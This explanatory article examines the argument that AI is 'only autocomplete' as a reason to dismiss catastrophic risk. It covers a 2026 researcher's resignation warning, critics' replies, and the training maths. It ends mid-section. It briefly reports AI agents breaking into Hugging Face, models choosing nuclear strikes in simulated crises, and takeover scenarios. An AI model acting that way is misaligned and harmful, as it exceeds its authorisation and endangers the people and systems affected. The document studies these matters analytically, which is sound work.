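# "It's Only Autocomplete": Doubt About AI Capability as a Reason to Dismiss Catastrophic Risk

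## The argument, who makes it and what it assumes

Capability skepticism is the view that AI systems can do much less than their makers and the press claim. Many people who hold it also treat it as a reason to dismiss catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass deaths or the lasting breakdown of vital systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. They usually sum up the argument by saying that AI is "only autocomplete", like the keyboard feature that suggests the next word of a text message. They nearly always mean language models, which are neural networks that take in text and give a probability for each possible next token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, so the phrase has some basis in fact. People have used it against extinction warnings since at least 2023,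 and a resignation in September 2026 prompted them to use it again.

### The warning of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He had spent about three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of his thread on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the resulting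 mind. RL, or reinforcement learning, is training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, such as for a correct answer or a finished task. The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Constantin (2026), *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said, "I think the risk from present models is low," which much of the later commentary left out. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning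 AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the degree extinction would require.

So the people who raised the alarm had already granted a good part of the capability skeptic's case, including that today's chatbots cannot kill everyone. But Coxon told CNN that current models could hack into things and perhaps do a lot of damage to infrastructure, which would count as a catastrophe under the definition above if the damage were wide and lasting enough. He had in mind a July attack, which he called a "warning shot", in which agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs are actions and the results come back as input. In an August assessment quoted in International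 Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as low but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

### How the dismissals sounded

Two of the most powerful people to dismiss the warning did not mention the limits of AI. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Department of Defense, called it a doom loop. According to Yang Chen, reporting for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he described it as fear of data centers and fear of change packed into one well-written tweet, and said that free markets, cooperation across the industry and contact with government could contain the harms. His department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to extinction, he said he had none,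 according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. He was concerned instead about failing to "win AI" against China, a worry that makes little sense unless AI is powerful.

The autocomplete argument itself came from commentators. Nolan Higdon, a media scholar writing in Random Length News, described AI as language models "rapidly generating statistical predictions", called it "not intelligent at all" and blamed the coming damage on "glorifying autocomplete systems". This Is Common Sense, a commentary site, quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson as saying that today's AIs are "fundamentally about prediction" and are not necessarily taking action. The site's writer hopes Chilson is right but expects someone to eventually connect the predictor to a mechanism that acts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already combined a predictor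 with such a mechanism.

Others make the argument by describing AI as a tool. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times column, argues that the systems that had supposedly gone rogue were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged the behavior and then stopped watching. The column also cites Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who complains that researchers have always applied words like "thinking" and "understanding" too glibly to processing that is very unlike a human's. An essay in Prospect discusses the "glorified auto-complete" claim and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known answer that humans, when speaking, are next-word predictors too. The essayist replies that this "will be news to linguists and cognitive scientists".

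The argument appears in its barest form in TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, had published a one-sentence statement, signed by scientists and company heads, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The TechTalks writer found it "ludicrous" to put "a model that predicts the next word" at the level of those threats, and added that pandemics and nuclear weapons actually exist and everyone understands how they kill.

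### The four premises

Few people who use the argument spell it out, and most leave some of it to the listener. Written in full, it has four premises:

1. Today's AI systems are only word predictors, only mathematics or only tools.
2. Nothing of that kind could do what a catastrophe takes, as the systems' everyday failures show.
3. A catastrophe would take general or superhuman AI with goals of its own.
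4. If today's systems cannot do it, nothing needs doing today.

It follows from these premises that one may set the warnings aside. "General" AI in premise 3 means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across the whole range of cognitive work, not just at a single task such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins.

The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. A skeptic could give up the description of AI as a word predictor and lose rather little, because a system that keeps failing at simple tasks looks weak whatever its mechanism. Proving the description would not be enough, because the skeptic would still have to show that a word predictor cannot do dangerous things, and people who say "only" tend to assume this without arguing for it. The argument also assumes that a catastrophe would require general or superhuman AI.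 If that is true, it is enough to point out that current models fall well short of a human mind, or that they want nothing. But if a less capable system could be enough, for example by helping a human attacker through a few hard steps, then this shortfall is a much weaker reason to dismiss the risk than it seems.

People state premise 4 least often, but in the context of September 2026 the argument depends on it most. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about systems that did not yet exist. The first three premises, even if fully accepted, support only a conclusion about present models, and Hubinger had offered nearly the same conclusion himself. To justify doing nothing, a listener must also believe that dangerous systems are too far off to matter, or that there will be time to prepare once they appear. The TechTalks writer assumes this without defending it when he or she remarks that nuclear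 weapons "actually exist."

### Positions that are easy to confuse with it

Some of the loudest replies to Coxon were about money. Kat Tenbarge, in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026), called apocalyptic talk "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to steer regulation. The tech critic Paris Marx made the same argument in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World So It Can Fill Its Pockets*. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, allowed that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as both companies approached a stock market listing. Coxon denied that it was a stunt. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before his equity would have vested, so he at least gave up money by leaving.

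Some critics charge that AI companies talk up danger as marketing. If they are right, statements from people inside the companies are weaker evidence, and a reader with nothing else to go on should become less worried. But this would not show what the systems can do, since a firm may profit from publicizing a real danger, and a researcher with no stake may be mistaken. People often combine this charge with capability skepticism because both involve accusing the industry of exaggeration, but a person can hold either view without the other.

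Another complaint is that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present problems. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in the Prospect essay that rules built around "a future fantasy" make us lose sight of where power lies now. Sam Biddle wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the technology world was too busy dreaming up imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one that had flared up between nuclear powers. Whether such warnings crowd out other work is a question about politics and the press, and they could do so even if the risk of extinction were substantial. The complaint also doesn't require a low opinion of AI. Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* worries about distraction from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, but grants that mass death from the misuse of AI well short of superintelligence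 is "a real possibility". It doubts only that a rogue superintelligence would cause extinction, which it calls unlikely, not impossible.

Another kind of doubt is about forecasts. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, observes in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ greatly, and infers that the forecasters are "clueless". Her argument gives equal reason to distrust Hubinger's 10% and a confident estimate of zero.

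Higdon also talks of autocomplete, and his position resembles the autocomplete argument more closely than any other, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He believes that AI threatens "catastrophic outcomes" because people have put unintelligent systems in charge of decisions that intelligent humans used to make. He thinks the danger is greater the less competent the machine is and the more people trust it. His examples vary in quality, and some rest on little more than what is "widely believed", but the form of his reasoning is good. He accepts the description in premise 1 and the failures in premise 2, but denies that a catastrophe requires a superhuman mind. A person who says "it's only autocomplete" may therefore be arguing that nobody should worry or that everybody should.

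### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

The technology journalist Casey Newton ran into this ambiguity in December 2024. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* he sorted critics of AI into two camps. Critics outside the industry, by his account, mostly hold that "AI is fake and sucks"; critics who work on it or study it closely hold that AI is "real and dangerous". He set out what he took the outsiders to believe:

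- Language models cannot become superintelligent, because they are predictive and do not understand concepts as humans do.
- Making them bigger has begun to bring diminishing returns.
- These limits are permanent, or may well be.
- The companies will therefore probably never earn their money back.

From these beliefs, he wrote, people draw a further conclusion that they rarely state, that superintelligence is unlikely to come soon, if ever.

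Newton objected that this camp focuses on what AI does badly while engineers keep extending what it can do. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the sums that large companies were spending as evidence that the technology was real, but these figures show demand rather than what a model can do. As evidence that it was dangerous, he quoted Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. A count of attempts does not show how much of the rise was due to AI or how good the attacks were. Newton's stronger point was that models had become much more useful in two years, while skeptics had to keep changing the list of embarrassing failures they passed around.

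Newton associated the skeptical view mainly with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, although he conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Marcus answered within a day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He objected that the whole essay rested on a false dichotomy, the assumption that an AI that is stupid or overrated cannot be dangerous. He argued that a system that cannot tell what is true is useful for propaganda, and that one known to make things up could still be used to choose targets for weapons. He also did not hold the view that superintelligence might never come. He had told Newton by email that AGI would arrive, though it would need new ideas beyond larger language models.

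Dave Karpf, an academic critic of the technology industry, added a distinction missing from Newton's two camps. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he argued that some technologies work as intended and have bad results when they spread, while others don't work well enough but institutions build them into important systems anyway. His example of the second kind was Shotspotter, a network of sound sensors on buildings and utility poles that is supposed to locate gunfire for the police. In 2012 the press worried about privacy, assuming the sensors worked. By 2024 an audit had found that the system was wasting New York police officers' time. Karpf says its error rates had always been too high, and cities bought it because they trusted the sales pitch and assumed it would improve. If it had failed in a laboratory, only the investors would have suffered. Karpf thinks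 generative AI works better than Shotspotter, but its makers also promise far more, and he would like someone to ask, before a government deploys autonomous weapons, whether they work.

A third reply questioned how many skeptics believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. In Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, divided the skeptics into eight groups, with Marcus in a category of his own, and asked whether each group believes this. He answered no for seven of them. They include cognitive scientists who doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI, scholars who study technology as an instrument of oppression, and what Riley calls the Princeton school, who rather like AI and do not expect it to kill everyone. Only the group he labels neo-Luddite, journalists who expect generative AI to be abandoned, got a "kind of".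 Riley counts himself a member of the movement and says he is describing it as he sees it, so this is an informed insider's account rather than a survey. Still, when he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only people from the neo-Luddite group.

Newton's critics were more accurate than he was about who believes what. The people he had in mind mostly think that AI is dangerous, and several had been saying so for years. But Marcus went too far when he dismissed as silly the idea that some unnamed group of people takes comfort from his criticisms of language models. The TechTalks writer of 2023 had reasoned in just that way, arguing from next-word prediction that AI poses no threat comparable to nuclear war, and an argument can be common in ordinary conversation even if no prominent scholar makes it. Newton's list also shows where that reasoning goes wrong. Even if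 every item on the list were true, it would support a conclusion only about superintelligence. To take comfort about catastrophe in general, one must also assume that nothing less than superintelligence could cause one, and both Marcus and Karpf reject that assumption.

### Doubting the machines and fearing them

Marcus has held both halves of this position in public for years. He is among the most skeptical well-known scientists on AI capability. He called language models "autocomplete on steroids" in a GZERO Media podcast on their risks. In a 2026 Fortune article, summarized in Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI*, he argued that AGI remains science fiction for now and that companies blame AI for layoffs that have more mundane causes. Yet in March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Two months later he declined to sign the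 Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he asked why the signatories were working on the technology at all if they believed the statement.

Marcus's response to Coxon, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, posted on September 10, 2026, follows the same pattern. The title sounds like a flat dismissal, but in the text he defends Coxon against attacks on his character, credits him with showing what people inside the companies think, and finds good reason to believe that at least some of them mean it. He disputes the step from superintelligent machines to human extinction. For that to happen, he writes, machines would have to be trying to take over, which he does not believe they are or soon will be. They would also have to be superintelligent, which is "not true yet,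 though presumably true eventually", and people would have to be unable to unplug them. Even then, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen anyone who predicts that outcome treat the question with any sophistication.

Only some of this is skepticism about capability. The last objection would stand even if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, since it concerns how hard it is to kill everybody. It also applies only to extinction, not to lesser catastrophes, about which Marcus can sound as alarmed as anyone. In February 2026, when the US government was pressing Anthropic for unrestricted military use of its models, he published *Code Red for Humanity?*, in which he warned that unreliable generative AI in weapon systems without humans in the loop "could be catastrophic". He cited a study by Kenneth Payne of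 King's College London in which language models played out simulated nuclear crises. According to the press account Marcus relied on, several models chose the nuclear option in 95% of cases. The result matters only to the extent that governments let such systems make real decisions, which Marcus feared they would do.

Marcus does not accept premise 4 in any form. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that he warned on Fox Business on October 5, 2026, that AI will cost human lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework is enough. In his earlier reply to Newton, he wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about this was reason to start preparing at once, because the world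 needs a global treaty on AI and treaties tend to take a decade.

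## Whether "autocomplete" still describes language models

Tyler Austin Harper worded premise 1 carefully in *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, a June 6, 2025 essay in The Atlantic. He argued that language models do not think when they write, but make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The blogger jsr6720 quotes this sentence in *ai and the man behind the curtain* and admits that describing the output as statistically chained words is an oversimplification, but thinks it gets to the main point quickly.

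Calling a language model "autocomplete" can mean that it outputs one token at a time, that its makers trained it to predict text, or that it doesn't look beyond the next token. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A model could output one token at a time after being trained on something other than prediction, and a model trained only on prediction could still work out in advance how a sentence will continue.

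### One token at a time

"Autocomplete" accurately describes how language models produce output. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (BorisTheBrave, 2026) describes the procedure. A program gives the model the text so far, and the model returns a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, so a 500-token reply takes 500 rounds.

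The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls the part that returns the probabilities the "bare-bones" language model. He points out that it does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. A chatbot adds an inner loop, which draws one token after another until the reply is complete, and an outer loop, which alternates between the user's messages and the replies. People call both the bare model and the finished chatbot "LLMs", so they can easily mistake a true statement about one for a statement about the other.

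In an earlier paper, Shanahan argued that a bare-bones language model has no real knowledge because all it does underneath is predict sequences. Some readers took him to mean that ChatGPT is "just" a next-token predictor, but he rejects that reading. He still thinks it is misleading to say without caveats that a simple chatbot has beliefs, since it cannot look at a pot to check whether it is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" fits better as builders add vision, tools and bodies.

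### What pretraining rewards

For pretraining, "prediction" is exactly the right word. BorisTheBrave shows how one sentence yields many exercises: "The" should lead to "cat", "The cat" to "sat", "The cat sat" to "on". After each exercise the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the correct token becomes more likely. It repeats this tens of trillions of times. The quantity that it tries to make small is the loss:

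$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $T$ for the number of tokens in the training text, and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The expression $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given the earlier ones. The loss is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with a minus sign to make it positive, since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. The loss is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that came next.

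Suppose a question appears often in the training text, and people follow it with a wrong answer, A, 70% of the time and the correct answer, B, 30% of the time. Assume each answer is a single token. If the model gives A the probability $q$, its average loss on this question is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$. This loss is smallest, about 0.61, at $q = 0.7$, and infinite at $q = 0$, where the model always gives the correct answer. So pretraining pushes the model toward giving the wrong answer 70% of the time, because people write it that often.

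The skeptic's description is accurate for pretraining, which trains a model to represent the truth only to the extent that doing so helps it predict what someone wrote.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

To make a chatbot, developers next train the model on selected pairs of instructions and good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. The model is usually still learning to predict text, with the same kind of loss. Developers then use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences or on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote in December 2025 that reinforcement learning from automatically checked, or "verifiable", rewards had become the new major stage of training that year.

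This stage has a different objective, which the training program tries to make large:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ now stands for a problem drawn from a collection $D$, and $y$ for a complete answer that the model itself produces. The model with its current weights, called the policy, is $\pi_\theta$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to problem $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over problems and answers. The model as it was before this stage is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL term (named for Kullback and Leibler, who devised it) measures how much the new model differs from the old one. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. $\beta$ sets how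 heavily that difference counts.

The reward term does not depend on what anyone wrote next. Human text affects the result only through the starting model and the penalty for diverging from it.

Suppose that, for the same question, B earns a reward of 1, A earns nothing, and $\beta = 0.5$. The best compromise between reward and drift comes from multiplying each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. B goes from 0.3 to $0.3 \times e^2$, or about 2.22, while A stays at 0.7. Dividing 2.22 by the total of 2.92 gives B a probability of about 0.76. Always giving B would earn the full reward of 1 minus a drift penalty of 0.60, leaving 0.40, whereas giving B with probability 0.76 leaves about 0.54. A smaller $\beta$ would move the model closer to always giving B. *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports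 that recent work on long reasoning usually leaves out the drift penalty because developers expect the model to move far from where it began.

The new model predicts the original text less accurately than the old one, and its loss on this question has risen from 0.61 to about 1.08. It now answers correctly about three times in four on a question that people mostly get wrong, which would be unexpected if it were just an autocomplete.

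Garrin McGoldrick uses chess to explain the difference, in a post that Downes (2026) summarizes. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another, trained partly on games it generated itself, picks the move with the best chance of winning. Both produce a next move, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to language models, since a chess program can check every game against fixed rules, and developers have no such check for much of what people ask a chatbot.

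### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens them

A skeptic can accept all of this and still argue that reinforcement learning only changes the probabilities of answers the model learned to give through prediction. The arithmetic gives that argument some support. Suppose the question has another correct answer, C, to which the original model assigns zero probability. Zero multiplied by $e^2$ is zero, so C's probability stays at zero no matter how large its reward would be.

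Real networks normally give every token a probability above zero, but a solution hundreds of tokens long can be so improbable that it never appears during training, so training cannot reward it. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) treats this as a key bottleneck of the method. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model produce a group of answers to each problem. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two answers out of eight are correct, each of those scores about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model gets no useful signal from the problem, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) explains.

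Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much this matters. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes an automatic check. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will solve a problem within 256 attempts about 92% of the time, so a large k reveals solutions that the model can reach but rarely does. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. One run on competition mathematics, which started from a purely pretrained model with 7 billion weights, gave these results:

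| Steps of reinforcement learning | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at solving a problem on the first try but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Given enough attempts, the pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23.

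With hundreds of attempts, a model can also hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the pretrained model's rarest successes in that competition. In five of the six clear cases, they found at least one sound derivation. They concluded that the pretrained model could already reason this way and that reinforcement learning made it do so more often. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

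Two replies from 2026 dispute how general this limit is. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) targeted problems on which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to a few of them, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Of the 538 cases in which an original model had failed, 226 became solvable. But total failures fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases where the originals had succeeded.

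Because a teacher supplied the missing solutions, this experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find them unaided. Cai and colleagues also ran the ordinary method for comparison. It lowered the 256-attempt score by 0.5 points on average, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. But individual results varied widely. One model rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on a set of competition problems, while another fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on a different test. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found seems to be a rather uneven tendency.

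Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models without a teacher. They invented puzzles with unfamiliar rules, including an encrypted navigation system and a simplified Enigma machine, and rewarded models only for single operations. They then tested the models on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a model had previously failed to solve in 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which they defined as a success rate of at least one in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable chains was about 60%.

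The proposed explanation is that the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time will get five in a row right about 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). At 70% per step, it will succeed 16.8% of the time. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, practice on other problems can help it find a solution that it would be very unlikely to find by practicing that problem alone. The example with answers A, B and C leaves this out because it considers only one question.

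Yue and colleagues could reply that, by their definition, the original model could do it already, since a chain with a 0.24% chance of success has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Most of the "original" models in Wang's experiment had also been through instruction tuning, which makes the comparison less clean than one that starts from pretraining alone. The two sides disagree partly about how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. That frequency matters in practice, because a person without an answer key cannot pick out the one good solution in several hundred.

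Neither outcome would help the autocomplete argument much. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the first stage of training does not set the finished model's limits. If it only sharpens existing abilities, then a fairly small model trained only to predict text already had about two-thirds of these competition problems within its reach, so predicting text must teach more than the word "autocomplete" suggests. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning, or training in which a model acts and sees the results, would add abilities the original model lacked.

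### Looking past the next token

Although the pretraining loss scores each token separately, a model may still work out what is coming later in the text, because doing so can often help it predict the present token. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it does.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the computations inside language models, tested whether a model plans its rhymes in advance in the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found active patterns inside it that stood for "rabbit" and "habit", and the finished line ended in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green",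 it wrote one ending in "green". These interventions show, as the patterns alone could not, that the model was using the rhyme word to build the words leading up to it.

A later Anthropic paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), examined how the same model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. This is harder than it sounds because the model receives tokens, not letters. The researchers found that the model keeps an internal count of the characters on the current line and combines it with the line's width and the length of the likely next word. So when the model decides whether to break the line, it already has an estimate of the word that would follow the break.

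Both findings come from Anthropic's study of one of its own small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the team found signs of planned rhymes in only about half of the poems it examined. The model had been through every stage of training, so the experiments do not show which stage produced the planning. Planning a rhyme one line ahead is also very different from planning to act in the world. But the planned rhymes are enough to refute the general claim that language models plan no further than the next token.

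### How tokens become actions

Keyboard autocomplete suggests a word and waits. A language model can do more if a developer puts it in a loop with tools, which works roughly like this:

1. A program gives the model a task and a description of the tools available, such as a command that opens a file.
2. The model outputs tokens, some of which form a request to use a tool, in a format agreed in advance.
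3. The program recognizes the request, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model continues from this longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it.

A language model connected to tools still only returns probabilities for the next token. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism, but argues that when the model runs in a loop with tools, prediction can work as a policy for choosing actions. He cites GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin writes that the system has changed even though the predictor has not. The comparison covers several models, so the tools may not account for the whole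 gap.

Neil Chilson's remark that today's AIs are about prediction and not necessarily about taking action therefore applies to Shanahan's bare-bones model but not to an agent. The loop also makes sharpening more important than it sounds. An agent that must get 20 steps right in a row and cannot recover from errors will succeed about 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. Training that only made existing skills more dependable could therefore turn a useless agent into a capable one.

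### Piper's reply to Harper

The journalist Kelsey Piper replied to Harper in 2026 in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She called the prediction story "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely technically false but always misleading. To show what a real text predictor does, she installed the "base" version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that has only been pretrained. She typed "who was the president in 1880", and it continued the sentence with an invented clause about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the request as more text to continue and produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and her old documents. Claude, given the same request, wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes.

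The demonstration makes the effect of later training easy to see, but it also changes the underlying model. GPT-2 is tiny and old, as Piper partly concedes when she calls it a very weak predictor. The pretrained models that Yue and colleagues tested were much stronger, and they solved hard mathematics problems without any instruction tuning, although often in a messy format. So Piper goes too far when she credits almost all of the intelligent behavior of chatbots to the work done after pretraining.

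She also asks how a machine that only outputs the most likely token could produce deliberately improbable text on request. A defender of Harper can reply that surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it. Her argument from performance is better. While she worked on the article, Claude was editing the code of a video game for her. When the game crashed, Claude found the newest screenshot on her desktop, read the error message and reported a fix, and the game then ran. This is one user's experience with one kind of task, but it is an example of the tool loop, which Harper's account of how models write leaves out.

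One of Piper's readers commented that Harper was right, because all language models at all stages are next-token predictors. The reader added that tuning shifts the probabilities and that almost all of the information comes from the base model. Much of this is correct. A tuned model does return probabilities for the next token, and the results of Yue and colleagues fit the idea that pretraining supplies most of what the model can do. The reader also corrects Piper where she writes as if tuning replaced the predictor with another kind of machine.

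The problem is the word "predictor", which normally implies that there is something to predict. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token that a person wrote. After reinforcement learning, its probabilities no longer estimate what any body of text would contain. In the worked example, people write A 70% of the time, but the tuned model gives it a probability of 24%. The tuned model predicts the next token of its own output only in the sense that anything producing text in order does, including a person typing. Used this way, the label no longer implies any limit on what the system can do.

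## What follows from calling a system "nothing but" its parts

Suppose Piper's reader was right, and a language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. To get from there to premise 2, the skeptic needs a line in the middle:

1. The system only does X.
2. Nothing that only does X can do Y.
3. So the system cannot do Y.

Line 2 carries the argument.

### Arithmetic and cells

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Prospect rightly calls the victory "a matter of number-crunching". But anyone who had argued beforehand that Deep Blue could not win because it only did arithmetic would have been wrong, even though the description was accurate. A pocket calculator also does only arithmetic, but it cannot play chess, so knowing that a machine does only arithmetic is not enough to work out whether it can play.

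The same is true of brains. A human brain consists of cells that pass signals to one another, and no single cell can do algebra. Jellyfish also have nerve cells that pass signals, so a person who knew only that something ran on nerve cells couldn't tell whether it could do algebra.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes the point exact. Let $A$ stand for "the system has the ability" and $D$ for "the description is true":

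$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(\text{not }A\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

The last fraction is the odds that the system has the ability before anyone hears the description. If the description is equally likely to be true whether or not the system has the ability, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Every program on a digital computer does arithmetic, so hearing that a program "only does arithmetic" shouldn't change anyone's estimate of what it can do.

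Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, named the mistake the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be explained in less abstract, more deflating terms. Their example is a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings. It would be silly to infer from this that a piano cannot produce harmony. They add that the inference is valid if the critic also has evidence that such a system inherently lacks the capacity, a condition that people who use the label sometimes forget.

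They also think that the inner workings matter. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a good reply to anything a judge might say. It would pass for an intelligent adult, yet most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, because it only looks things up. Neural networks can memorize enormous amounts of their training data, so Millière and Buckner treat the claim that a language model is just a Blockhead as a hypothesis to test, and they argue that the evidence counts against it. A Blockhead would also be less dangerous than a system that can adapt, because it could recite a stored attack plan but could not adjust when the defenders did something unforeseen. Since "next-token prediction" could describe either kind of system, researchers have to study how a trained model behaves and what happens inside it to find out which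 kind it is.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

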